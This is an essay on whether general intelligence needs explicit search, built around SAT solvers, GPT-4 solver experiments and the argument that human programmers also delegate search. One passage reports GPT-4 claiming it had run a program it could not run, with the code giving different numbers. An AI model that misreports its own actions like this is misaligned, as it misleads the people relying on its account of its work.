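# Does general intelligence require explicit search and logic? The argument from human programmers and SAT solvers

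## Satisfiability, search and learned prediction

Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. SAT solvers are programs that solve this problem by combining systematic search with logical deduction. Engineers use them to check chip designs and software, and mathematicians have used them to settle problems that nobody could settle by hand.

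SAT also comes up in an argument about artificial intelligence. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, learn to predict text, and they often fail at problems that need exhaustive search. Some people conclude that general intelligence requires explicit search and logic, so learned prediction cannot amount to it. Others answer that human programmers cannot do such searches in their heads either, and use a SAT solver instead. Critics reply that this answer could be used to excuse almost any failure. To judge between these views, a reader needs to know something about both language models and SAT solvers, and to be clear about what "requires" means.

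### Formulas and assignments

A variable in SAT is either true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, so "a" and "not a" are both literals. A clause joins literals with "or", and a formula joins clauses with "and". An assignment gives every variable a value. It satisfies a clause if it makes at least one of the clause's literals true, and it satisfies the formula if it satisfies every clause. *The Science of Brute Force* (Heule and Kullmann, 2017) uses these definitions and calls a formula satisfiable if it has at least one satisfying assignment and unsatisfiable if it has none. In Quanta Magazine's *To Have Machines Make Math Proofs, Turn Them Into a Puzzle*, Marijn Heule, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, compares SAT to a very big sudoku board where each cell holds a zero or a one, with rules about how many of each can appear in a row or column.

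Each new variable doubles the number of possible assignments, because it can be true or false alongside every existing assignment. A formula with n variables has 2^n assignments, so 2 variables give 4, 9 give 512, and 50 give about a million billion.

Take the formula (a or b) and (not a or b) and (not a or not b). With only four assignments, one can check them all:

| a | b | Clause that fails |
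|---|---|---|
| true | true | (not a or not b) |
| true | false | (not a or b) |
| false | true | none |
| false | false | (a or b) |

The formula is satisfiable, and its only satisfying assignment makes a false and b true.

### How a solver searches

The classic method for solving satisfiability problems without filling in the whole truth table is DPLL, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, who developed it in the early 1960s. *Finding Hard Instances of the Satisfiability Problem* (Cook and Mitchell, 1997) describes it as a backtracking search through partial assignments, with two rules. If a clause has only one literal left, the procedure makes that literal true. If a variable appears only with "not", the procedure sets it to false, and if it appears only without "not", to true. When neither rule applies, the procedure picks a variable, tries one value, and tries the other if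 the first fails.

In the example every clause has two literals and both variables appear both ways, so the procedure has to guess:

1. Set a to true. The clause (a or b) now holds and drops out. The clause (not a or b) shrinks to b, and (not a or not b) shrinks to not b.
2. The clause b has one literal left, so b must be true.
3. The clause not b now has no way to come out true. This is a conflict.
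4. Go back to the guess and set a to false. Both clauses that contain "not a" now hold, and (a or b) shrinks to b.
5. Set b to true. Every clause holds, and the search stops with a solution.

Adding a fourth clause, (a or not b), makes the formula unsatisfiable. Setting a to true fails as before. Setting a to false reduces (a or b) to b and the new clause to not b, which is another conflict. The procedure has no values left to try, so it reports that the formula is unsatisfiable. Each of the four clauses excludes a different one of the four possible assignments, so no assignment satisfies them all.

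A "yes" is easy to check by substituting the assignment and looking at each clause, but checking a "no" means confirming that the search missed nothing. Heule and Kullmann's own proof of the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem takes up 200 terabytes. The problem asks whether every division of the whole numbers into two parts leaves some part containing a, b and c with a² + b² = c². Every division does, and the numbers up to 7,825 suffice to show it, but those numbers allow 2^7825 divisions. Cook and Mitchell describe local search, which guesses a complete assignment and keeps flipping single variables to repair it. It often finds solutions faster than DPLL does, sometimes much faster, but it can never establish that there are none.

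Most modern solvers add clause learning to DPLL. When such a solver reaches a conflict, it works out which choices caused it and adds a new clause that forbids that combination. In the small example, setting a to true led to both b and not b, so the solver would record the clause "not a" and never try a true again. This saves no work in so small an example, but the savings grow with the formula. Heule and Kullmann use the problem of coloring the numbers 1 to 9 red or blue so that no three different numbers of the same color satisfy a + b = c. Suppose 1 and 3 are both blue. Then 2 and 4 must be red (1 + 2 = 3 and 1 + 3 = 4), so 6 must be blue (2 + 4 = 6), so 7 and 9 must be red (1 + 6 = 7 and 3 + 6 = 9). But then 2, 7 and 9 are all red, and 2 + 7 = 9. The solver can record that 1 or 3 is red, which rules out 128 of the 512 colorings at once. With well-chosen guesses, six cases are enough to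 show that no coloring works. Techniques like this took solvers from formulas with thousands of clauses in the early 1990s to formulas with millions by 2017.

### How hard SAT is, and where

SAT matters beyond logic puzzles because it is NP-complete, which means roughly that any problem whose solutions are fairly short and quick to check can be translated efficiently into SAT. Finding a good translation, called an encoding, takes skill. Heule, who specializes in this work, told Quanta Magazine that solvers are extremely powerful once someone has found the right representation, and that language models might learn to provide it.

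The P versus NP question is whether any method can solve all such problems quickly. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, describe it as the question of whether a computer that can quickly check a solution can also quickly find one. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no, but as of late November 2026 nobody had published a proof either way. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson mentions in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the worst cases of 3-SAT (SAT with three literals per clause) need time exponential in the number of variables. That lowered his confidence that P≠NP from 97% to 95%, and it rose to 96% when both companies proved VP≠VNP, an algebraic analogue of P≠NP.

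Older statements that SAT "takes exponential time" therefore need care. In 1997 the best running-time guarantee Cook and Mitchell could give for 3-SAT was about 2^(0.582n). The refutation means that for any positive constant in place of 0.582, however small, an algorithm exists that achieves the bound. It does not imply that anyone has a faster solver. Cook and Mitchell already thought the refinements behind the 1997 record were too complex to help in practice. The lower bounds they survey apply to particular classes of algorithm, including DPLL, so a discovery about some other algorithm does not affect them.

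NP-completeness is also a statement about worst cases. The formula above has two literals per clause, and a computer can solve formulas of that type in time proportional to their length. Even with three literals per clause, most formulas may be easy. Researchers study this with random 3-SAT, in which they fix the number of variables, draw clauses of three literals at random, and measure how difficulty changes as the ratio of clauses to variables rises. In the experiments that Cook and Mitchell report, DPLL solved most formulas very quickly when the ratio was below about 3. Above about 6, the formulas were moderately difficult. Between those ratios, the work rose sharply and peaked near the ratio at which half of the formulas are satisfiable.

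The usual explanation is that a formula with few clauses has many solutions, so almost any sequence of guesses reaches one, while a formula with very many clauses produces contradictions after a few guesses. Between these extremes, a solver can search far down a branch before finding that it contains no solution. For large formulas, this hard region lies near 4.27 clauses per variable, or about 427 clauses for 100 variables. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026), which tests language models on such formulas, shows the same pattern for a clause-learning solver on 75 variables and places the critical ratio at about 4.26. A report that a system "fails at SAT" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the formulas and their ratio of clauses to variables.

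### What a language model does

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one of the likely tokens, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. During training, the developers adjust the network's numerical weights, often hundreds of billions of them, so that the probabilities fit a huge body of real text. They don't write rules for backtracking or shrinking clauses, so if the network does anything like that, it learned to, which is what "learned prediction" means here. The network also does only a limited amount of computation for each token, which strongly affects what it can search.

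One way around the limit is to let the model write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, which it can read back before it answers. For the small formula, the model might carry out DPLL in writing by trying a as true, deducing that b must be true, finding that the last clause fails, and then trying a as false. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning that rewards chains of thought ending in good answers, and the models learn to write long chains that often include checks and fresh starts.

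A model can also call a tool. It writes a request in a format that the surrounding software recognizes, and the software runs a program such as a SAT solver and adds the result to the text the model reads.

A search could happen inside the network while it computes a single token, in the chain of thought, or in an outside program. People who argue about whether "the model" can search often have different places in mind.

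### The case for search and symbols

The classic statement of the view that intelligence needs search and logic is *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), Newell and Simon's Turing Award lecture. They proposed two hypotheses, one of which is that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". A physical symbol system is a machine that holds symbols, combines them into expressions, and runs processes that create, change, copy and destroy those expressions. The symbols must be able to stand for things, including the machine's own processes. By "necessary" Newell and Simon meant that any system with general intelligence will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system. By "sufficient" they meant that any large enough physical symbol system can be organized to show general intelligence, with a scope like that of human action.

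Under their heuristic search hypothesis, such a system solves problems by generating candidate structures and modifying them step by step until one passes the test for a solution. They argued that it has to work this way because its resources are limited and having a test for solutions doesn't provide a method for producing them. In chess, for example, nobody has a procedure that directly outputs a winning strategy, even though everyone who knows the rules can recognize checkmate.

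Newell and Simon held that the amount of search is no measure of intelligence. Chess programs of their day examined up to a million branches, while grandmasters seldom looked at more than a hundred. They attributed much of a master's skill to some 50,000 stored patterns, each of which suggests moves worth considering, and spoke of substituting recognition for search. They also liked the puzzle of whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares of a checkerboard with two opposite corners cut off. One could try every arrangement, or notice that the missing corners have the same color while every domino covers one square of each color, which makes a full covering impossible. A defender of learned prediction could accept most of this account, in which a system that knows enough goes straight to the answer and searches only when its knowledge runs out.

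Newell and Simon presented both hypotheses as empirical claims that could prove false. It is hard to say whether language models support or undermine the first. A model reads and writes strings of tokens, can correct what it wrote earlier, and can run programs with a tool, all of which loosely fits their definition of a symbol system. Between tokens, however, it does arithmetic on long lists of numbers that nobody designed to stand for anything. Newell and Simon complained that the rival theories of their time were so vague that one could reinterpret them as symbol systems. The "necessary" half of their own hypothesis is now similarly hard to refute, because a determined supporter could count almost any successful machine as a symbol system.

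A more recent argument comes from *My argument against AGI* (Veres, 2022), a forum post written for a prize competition on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive. Veres responds to supporters of neural networks who infer that human intelligence does not rest on classical symbol systems, meaning rules that operate on structured symbols as in formal logic. They reason that early AI relied on such systems and failed, whereas neural networks work differently and succeed. Veres replies that neural networks also write correct Python, so the same reasoning would imply that Python is not a classical symbolic system, even though people designed it as one. Veres concludes that we can infer nothing from a network's success at a task about the competence that underlies the task in humans. Veres also argues that networks mimic symbolic systems well where examples are plentiful but struggle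 where they are not, as in planning, and that there is no good reason to expect AGI from them.

The reductio works against its target, since a network that writes valid Python does not show how people write it or how Python works. This removes one argument for optimism about networks, but it does not show that they have a limit. Commenters under the post argued that brains are networks too, and asked what stops an artificial network from acquiring whatever symbolic ability brains have. Veres replied that the two differ in many ways, for instance in how they learn, but did not say which difference would block symbol manipulation. One commenter added that a machine might match human intelligence without working as human minds do, in which case the nature of human cognition would not determine what machines can do.

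### The case for learned prediction

The other side holds that general ability can emerge from learned prediction, given enough data, computing power and further training. The strong form of this view is the scaling hypothesis. *No shortcuts to knowledge*, a forum essay, describes the hypothesis and argues against it, claiming that systems that learn by constructing programs can generalize from little data in ways that neural networks cannot at any scale.

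Later events have counted against the specific limits proposed for language models. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859, in its generalized form. The title of Aaronson (2026), *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, mocks people who use "stochastic parrots" as a dismissive label for language models. Training data do not contain many finished proofs of famous open problems, so Veres's doubts about planning and creativity look much weaker after this result. It is less clear how far the result favors prediction over symbols. The models produced something that no purely symbolic system had produced, but the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a formal language in which an ordinary rule-based program, itself a symbolic system, checks every step.

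### Three meanings of "requires"

Part of the disagreement comes from the claim itself, since "general intelligence requires search and logic" can mean at least three things.

The claim that general intelligence requires search can mean that search is part of what intelligence is, so a system that never searched would not be intelligent however good its answers were. Newell and Simon come close to this when they write that a symbol system exercises its intelligence in problem solving by search. They could say so because they used "search" broadly enough to include solving AX + B = CX + D, where each step leads to the next without branching. If search is that broad, failure on hard SAT formulas is weak evidence that a system lacks it.

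The claim that general intelligence requires explicit search and logic can be a claim about design, that engineers must build in search and symbols because training will not produce them. Veres argues for this when calling for "a very different sort of architecture". The claim is hard to establish from test scores alone, since a model that fails today may only have had too little training or the wrong kind. A single generally intelligent system that had learned to search without a built-in procedure would refute it. When questioned, Veres partly retreats, granting that artificial networks can represent classical symbolic computations and that it would be fine if someone got a modern network to do so.

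The remaining claim is that a generally intelligent system must be able to carry out search somehow, wherever the ability came from. This reading is the hardest to deny. Someone who could not work through the two-variable formula above, even with pencil and paper and plenty of time, would lack something that most people consider basic to reasoning. Many believers in learned prediction would agree, and would add that a model can carry out search in a chain of thought. The disagreement is then about what counts as carrying out search, and in particular whether a system, or a programmer with a laptop, has done so after handing a formula to a SAT solver or has only asked for the result.

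## The argument that human programmers delegate search too

Defenders of language models answer their critics with the example of a programmer who has a large scheduling problem. The programmer does not try out schedules one by one but gives the constraints to a SAT solver, and nobody thinks the programmer less intelligent for it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Language models working alone fail at problems that need exhaustive search.
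2. People working alone fail at such problems too, and hand them to solvers.
3. People are generally intelligent.
4. So failure at exhaustive search when working alone does not show a lack of general intelligence.

The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3. The critic assumes that every generally intelligent system can do such searches unaided, and people are a counterexample. Premise 1 only explains why anyone raises this assumption, so the conclusion would still hold if models became good at search.

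Bayes' rule helps show how much the argument establishes. When a system fails a test, the rule multiplies the odds that it is generally intelligent by the probability that a generally intelligent system would fail, divided by the probability that any other system would. On a random formula with several hundred variables in the hard region, almost every system without a solver fails, so both probabilities are close to 1 and the odds barely change. Suppose instead that the formula has three variables, and that generally intelligent systems fail it 5% of the time and other systems 90% of the time. A failure then divides the odds by 18.

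So the argument removes a reason to doubt that a model is intelligent, but only for problems that people also fail to solve. It gives no reason to think the model is intelligent, because failing at these problems isn't evidence either way. Positive evidence has to come from what the system does instead of searching, such as noticing that a problem suits a solver, encoding it correctly and checking the answer.

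### Kautz's three houses

In *Tools Are All You Need* (2024), Henry Kautz, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, tried to provide evidence of that kind. He gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a puzzle about three houses in a row, A, B and C. Each house has a different owner (Alice, Bob or Charles) and a different pet (a bird, a cat or a dog). Alice has the cat, the dog does not live next door to the cat, and Charles lives somewhere to the right of Alice.

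The cat and the dog must be at opposite ends, with the bird between them. Charles must live on Alice's right, so she and the cat live in A. GPT-4 first wrote a correct arrangement, with Charles and the bird in B and Bob and the dog in C. It then tried Alice in B, which puts the dog next door to the cat, and wrote that only this second arrangement satisfied all the conditions.

Kautz then wrote a prompt telling GPT-4 how to call a SAT solver, which it could do by writing the word SOLVE followed by a formula. GPT-4 translated the puzzle into 33 constraints on 18 variables with names like "OwnerAisAlice". A small program converted these to clauses and passed them to the solver Kissat, which returned the arrangement GPT-4 had earlier found and rejected. GPT-4 put the result into English and checked it against the clues, this time correctly.

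The encoding was correct, and only two of its 262,144 possible assignments satisfy it. Neither GPT-4 nor Kautz mentions the second solution, which swaps Bob and Charles. Kissat stops at the first satisfying assignment it finds, so to check whether that solution is the only one, the user has to add a clause that excludes it and run the solver again.

### The help GPT-4 needed

Kautz then took a puzzle from a website about four ambassadors standing side by side. The solver has to work out each one's country, tie color, years of experience and field of expertise. The puzzle doesn't state the rule that no two ambassadors share a country or any other value. GPT-4 left these uniqueness constraints out of its formula, so the formula allowed far too many answers. Kautz added a prompt that explained this type of puzzle with a small example. The prompt also told GPT-4 to include the uniqueness constraints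 and to ask if it was unsure of the problem type.

The formula and the solver's output in the draft's appendix show that GPT-4 made an error even with that help, although Kautz reports that it encoded the puzzle correctly. One clue places the yellow tie somewhere to the left of the ambassador with two years of experience, so the yellow tie cannot be in the fourth and last position. GPT-4 encoded what follows if the yellow tie is first, second or third, but left out the rule that it cannot be fourth, and the solver put it there.

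| Position | Solver's answer | Answer that fits every clue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | red tie, 8 years | red tie, 8 years |
| 2 | purple tie, 5 years | yellow tie, 5 years |
| 3 | blue tie, 2 years | purple tie, 2 years |
| 4 | yellow tie, 7 years | blue tie, 7 years |

The solver made no mistake, but three of the four ties are wrong because GPT-4 left out a rule. In the three-house puzzle, it had included the equivalent rule that Alice cannot live in the last house. Such omissions are easy to make and hard to spot among a hundred-odd lines of constraints, and human programmers make them too. The usual protection is to check the answer against the original clues, as GPT-4 did for the houses, but the appendix ends with the solver's output and shows no such check for the ties.

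The last problem is to determine whether a conclusion follows from some facts. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? GPT-4 added "a married person is looking at an unmarried person" to the formula as a constraint. A solver can then determine only whether the statement could be true, not whether it must be. Kautz explained the standard method, which is to add the negation of the conclusion and check whether the formula becomes unsatisfiable. GPT-4 then did this, got the answer "unsatisfiable" and explained it correctly. The conclusion follows because if Anne is unmarried, Jack is looking at an unmarried person, and if she is married, she is looking at one.

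Kautz obtained these results in the summer of 2024, months before OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that a general-purpose OpenAI reasoning model solved a famous open problem in mathematics, the unit distance problem, in one attempt in May 2026. GPT-4's trouble with three houses therefore doesn't show that current models would have any. The case study still shows which jobs remain when a solver does the search. Someone has to recognize the type of problem, supply what the puzzle leaves unsaid, ask the solver the right question and catch mistakes in the encoding. Kautz did a good part of this for GPT-4, which usually needed only one explanation.

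### A third view: logic outside the network

Kautz concluded from these small examples that a language model with reasoning tools is "sufficient to create true artificial intelligence". The argument borrows the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, effortless Type I thinking and slow, deliberate Type II thinking. Kautz holds that intelligence consists of both types plus consciousness. Language models do Type I thinking, which for Kautz includes understanding sentences, translating between languages and generalizing from a single example. With formal tools, they can also do Type II thinking. They can reflect on their own earlier statements too, which Kautz takes as a sign that they may be conscious. Kautz therefore considers it a reasonable hypothesis that they are intelligent, and wants researchers to adopt and explore it. The University of Virginia's *Neurosymbolic Reasoning*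 page lists the paper as forthcoming in *AI Magazine* in 2025.

This differs from both positions in the original dispute. Kautz wants explicit logic in the system, as did Newell and Simon, whose work on automated theorem proving the draft cites, but agrees with the believers in learned prediction that there is no need to replace the neural network, since it can call a separate program for the logic. Kautz grants that a network could in principle carry out any algorithm, but thinks that implementing a theorem prover inside one would be "computationally perverse". This is an argument about efficiency, so it supports explicit logic as the sensible way to get reliable deduction, but doesn't establish that a system without it could never be generally intelligent.

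The argument is weakest where it equates Type II thinking with what a solver does. Realizing that the ambassadors must come from different countries takes deliberate thought for many people, and no solver will do it for them. In the case study, Kautz supplied that step, not GPT-4 or Kissat. He expects models to get better at finding relevant background knowledge and calls for a systematic library of prompts to teach them the common types of problem. That may well work, but it makes the thesis a forecast about the learned part of the system, which is what the original disagreement was about.

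Engineers have proposed several other ways to combine neural networks with logic, an approach called neuro-symbolic AI. Course slides from Arizona State University (2022) present an earlier classification by Kautz. In some designs, symbolic rules guide the network's training or shape its structure. In another, a neural component handles the initial reasoning, like fast thinking in people, and a symbolic component does the slow thinking. Belle and Marcus, in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, call the approach a "broad church" and defend it against the view that scaling alone will be enough, citing large models' persistent trouble with reliable symbolic reasoning.

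Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, makes a more practical version of the argument in *LLMs as Parts of Systems*. Brooker asks what a model can do together with a database, a code interpreter or an SMT solver (a relative of the SAT solver that also handles things like arithmetic). One Amazon product uses a language model to extract rules from documents and facts from a chatbot's answer, then uses an SMT solver to check whether the two are consistent. Brooker's simplest example is a model that miscounts the letter r in a word but can write a one-line program that counts it correctly. A better model could count the letters itself, but Brooker estimates that this would cost about a million times as much.

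Brooker also answers an objection from the computer scientist Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that building human ideas about thinking into AI systems fails in the long run, and that general methods that exploit computing power win. Brooker replies that solvers contain what computer science has discovered about computation, not a theory of how people think. That seems right for a solver the model can choose to call or ignore. Brooker's argument doesn't depend on Kautz's claim about true intelligence, since a system can be useful whether or not that claim is true.

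### "People can't do it either"

The argument reached a much larger audience in June 2025, after researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which reported that reasoning models failed on large versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. In that puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so ten disks take at least 1,023.

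Zvi Mowshowitz collected the reactions in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*. Tony Ginart wrote that "humans aren't solving a 10 disk tower of Hanoi by hand either." Another commenter asked how many disks it would take before a person working in their head would refuse to go on. Mowshowitz answered three, by choice rather than for lack of ability. The economist Kevin Bryan compared the models to someone who has five minutes for a problem that needs an hour with pen and paper and sensibly gives an approximate answer.

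The fullest statement of the argument is Lawrence Chan's *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* (2025). Chan almost certainly could not write out 1,023 moves without a mistake, and would "write a script instead". By the critics' logic, Chan would lack generalizable reasoning. The models of the time could also write the script and explain how to solve the puzzle, which Chan takes as evidence that they understood it. This goes beyond the four-step argument by citing something the models could do in place of what they failed to do.

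Taken literally, Ginart's premise is false. Guinness World Records' *Fastest time to solve a 10 level Tower of Hanoi blindfolded* credits Fenice Schiller of Germany with a time of 8 minutes and 24 seconds on January 25, 2026, or about two moves a second. Most people would never try, but someone with real disks and some patience can follow a simple rule. The smallest disk moves every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and each turn in between is the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

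That rule also shows why the Tower of Hanoi is a poor stand-in for SAT. Solving the puzzle takes a long series of correct steps but no search. Chan similarly notes in a footnote that five disks take 31 moves under a fixed procedure, while a river-crossing puzzle with an 11-move solution requires searching through many possibilities. On a hard SAT formula, nobody knows the right guesses in advance. At Schiller's pace, a million-step search would take almost six days without a break, and solvers routinely do far larger ones. Premise 2 is therefore much easier to defend for SAT than for the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle that made the argument famous.

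Colin Fraser makes the opposing case in Mowshowitz's collection. He argues that anyone who can reliably carry out a sequence of logical steps can solve the Tower of Hanoi. The researchers gave the models the steps, and the models did not carry them out. Mowshowitz objects that the models' failure on one test doesn't show that they can't do the task, and that they may have had too little room to write. The objection is fair, but it also applies to people. The argument from human programmers requires that people can't solve ten disks by hand, and the fact that they don't is no evidence of that.

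### What counts as working alone

Premises 1 and 2 are both ambiguous about what counts as working alone. A person can work in their head, with pen and paper, or with a computer, and these correspond to the three places where a model's search can happen. A fair comparison matches a model that answers at once with a person working in their head, and a model that has a long chain of thought with a person who has pen and paper.

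*LLMs and Computation Complexity*, a forum post from April 2023, argued that the limit on computation per token keeps language models from solving computationally hard problems. One commenter replied that a person with limited time to think can also do only a limited amount of computation. Another pointed out that people get around the limit by writing things down, just as models do. The post's author partly agreed, admitting that they multiply small numbers in one mental step but need to write out larger ones.

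The same post shows that a model can give a correct answer alongside a plausible program without having delegated the search. The author asked GPT-4 to find four numbers in a list that added up to a target. The response contained a program, a claim that GPT-4 had run it, and four numbers with the right sum. But GPT-4 could not run code, and when the author ran the program, it produced a different set of numbers.

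Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe how easily comparisons between people and language models go wrong. One study found that people beat the models at sentences with deeply nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. Millière and Rathkopf want "species-fair" comparisons, in which both sides face similar demands apart from the ability being tested.

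People's generality depends partly on tools. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a forum essay from 2024, gives the example of tic-tac-toe in seven dimensions. The rules are easy to state, but hardly anyone could play it in their head without long training. Chan goes further and asks why anyone should judge the language model alone when the products people use already include a code interpreter and internet access. The whole system is the right thing to judge if the question is what AI can accomplish. But the original dispute was about whether learned prediction is enough, and answering that requires knowing which part of the system solved the problem. Someone who counts the solver as part of the AI has moved to Kautz's third view and conceded that explicit search belongs in the system.

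### Whether people and models fail for the same reason

The comparison is also less useful if the two failures have different causes. Psychologists distinguish competence (the underlying ability) from performance (how well someone does on a particular occasion). Millière and Rathkopf give the examples of a student who knows the material but fails out of nerves, and one who can't do a math problem mentally but succeeds at once with pen and paper. *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)* uses this distinction to argue that passing or failing one test does not prove that a model has or lacks an ability.

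The usual explanation for why people fail at search is that they lack memory and time. In The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun says that people are bad at chess because they lack the memory to explore a tree of moves. This explanation is plausible because people who understand backtracking can do it correctly on small problems and describe what they would do on larger ones. The same explanation should apply to a model if there is similar evidence for it.

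The three-houses puzzle that GPT-4 failed requires a search small enough for a person to do without a solver. Three owners and three pets can occupy three houses in only 36 ways, and the clues eliminate most of them immediately. GPT-4 had plenty of room to write and had already found a correct arrangement, but it then misjudged whether a worse one satisfied the clues. People make such mistakes too, but not because the search is too large. Kautz concedes that the models of the time were erratic "in a non-human manner", solving some hard problems and repeatedly failing easy ones, but answers that a system can be intelligent without having human intelligence. That position is reasonable, but someone who takes it can't also excuse the failures by saying that people have them too.

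It can be hard to decide which difficulties lie outside the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute over analogies between strings of letters. Lewis and Mitchell found that models did much worse when the puzzle used a shuffled alphabet, and concluded that the models lacked a general grasp of analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which models could not do reliably without a tool such as a Python interpreter. Counting is arguably not part of analogy, so this defense has some force. The defense is weaker for search, because backtracking consists mostly of keeping track of which guesses have failed, and a model that loses track while it can reread everything it has written is failing at the task itself.

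Critics can also set the standard too high. *Language Models as Models of Language (2024)* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging other minds against an inflated picture of human competence, for example by demanding near-perfect accuracy from a network while overlooking people's mistakes. A fair test of search would compare a model's errors with those of people given the same formulas, time and means of taking notes.

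### Are people general, and who made the solver?

Some researchers reject premise 3, although it looks like the safest of the three. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) argues that evolution made people specialists who cannot see their own blind spots. Even Magnus Carlsen, often considered the greatest chess player ever, is good only by human standards, since a program on an ordinary computer can play far better. If the paper is right, people are not an example of general intelligence without exhaustive search, and the argument loses its counterexample. But this objection does little to weaken the argument, because most people who ask whether a machine has reached general intelligence don't have in mind a standard that excludes every human.

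Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied to LeCun that brains are general in the sense that they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues respond that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems with the time and memory they actually have. Both statements can be true, but a defender of language models can't judge people by what they could do with unlimited paper and models by what they do in a fixed number of tokens, or the reverse.

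Hassabis also said, according to The Decoder, that it is amazing people could invent chess, however badly they play it. People invented SAT solvers too. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, replies that people built computers precisely to get past such limits. On this view, people showed their general intelligence by recognizing a weakness and devising a remedy, and a model that calls Kissat is only using the result.

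This objection to the four-step argument asks too much of individuals. Very few programmers could have invented DPLL or clause learning, and those who only use a solver are still generally intelligent. Premise 3 is therefore true of each of them individually, without counting Davis's or Putnam's work. The objection has more force against the claim that models are as capable as humanity, because humanity includes the people who wrote the solvers. A model has to recognize when a solver would help, encode the problem and check the answer to match an ordinary programmer, and it would also have to invent better ways of searching to match the whole field.

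## The reply that the comparison proves too much

An argument proves too much if the same reasoning would also establish something plainly false. Critics make this complaint about the argument from human programmers, in three versions that don't all object to the same thing. The first is that if programmers can leave search to a solver and still be intelligent, so can a ten-line script. The second is that the same reasoning would excuse any system's failure at anything. The third is that the argument gives people credit for an expert's thinking.

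### A script that forwards formulas

Suppose someone writes a script that reads a formula from a file, starts the solver Kissat and prints the result. The script can't search by itself, and neither can the programmer who wrote it. If this inability doesn't count against the programmer, it can't count against the script either.

Defenders of language models can agree, since the failure isn't evidence about the intelligence of either. There is plenty of other evidence about the script. For example, if it were given Kautz's puzzle about three houses in plain English, it would pass the text to Kissat, which would return an error.

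The script does refute the stronger claim that a system shows intelligence by returning a solver's correct answers, because it would score as well as Kissat on any file of formulas. The philosopher Ned Block describes a similar case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), where a two-way radio gives sensible replies as long as an intelligent person is talking at the other end. The radio is only a conduit and has no ability to answer. A language model that only copied ready-made clauses into a request to Kissat would also be a conduit.

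### A tool for every failure

After a model fails, it is easy to name a tool that would have helped. A calculator could have prevented a wrong sum, a search engine could have prevented an invented reference, and another model could have explained a misread question. If the existence of such a tool excuses the failure, no test can count against a model.

The argument's second premise blocks most of these excuses. It requires that people also fail at the task when working alone, and people don't usually need help to understand a simple question. But a determined defender can find an intelligent person with almost any single gap. Some intelligent people can't see, some can't do arithmetic, and some can't form new memories. It doesn't follow that anyone could have all these gaps at once and still be generally intelligent, so a fair judge has to consider the excuses together.

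Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, describe how tools can hide gaps in an AI's abilities. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They scored OpenAI's GPT-5 on ten broad abilities and gave it 57% overall but zero for storing new long-term memories. Developers make up for the missing memory by giving models very long texts to read and letting them search outside databases. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create a brittle illusion of generality. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) similarly argues that a system lagging behind people in even one of ten faculties can't match the generality of human intelligence.

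Both standards are set by what people can do, so neither justifies marking a model down for failing on a formula with several hundred variables. They are hard to apply, though. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that nobody has settled whether people and machines work with comparable memory, tools and prompts in tests adapted from human psychology.

Millière and Rathkopf propose that a factor excuses a failure only if it makes performance worse and is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. Their example is a study by Hu and Frank of whether models are sensitive to grammar. Hu and Frank asked models which sentence was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and also compared the probabilities that the models gave to the two sentences. The probabilities often showed a better grasp of grammar than the answers did. Answering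 questions about sentences is a separate skill from tracking grammar, so failure at it is excusable.

Under the same rule, lacking a solver does not excuse failure on a test of search, because the solver would do what the test measures. The rule does not settle whether lacking a solver excuses failure on a test of general intelligence, because the two sides disagree about whether search is independent of general intelligence.

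### Passing every question to an expert

If someone emailed every question to an expert and read out the excellent replies, nobody would credit the answers to the person reading. In Block's chess version, Jones uses a trick from a comic book to play two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other, and copying each grandmaster's moves in the other game. The grandmasters are in effect playing each other, so Jones is certain to score one point out of two, from a win and a loss or from two draws. Block concludes that a performance is misleading evidence of intelligence to the degree that it merely echoes the intelligence of another system.

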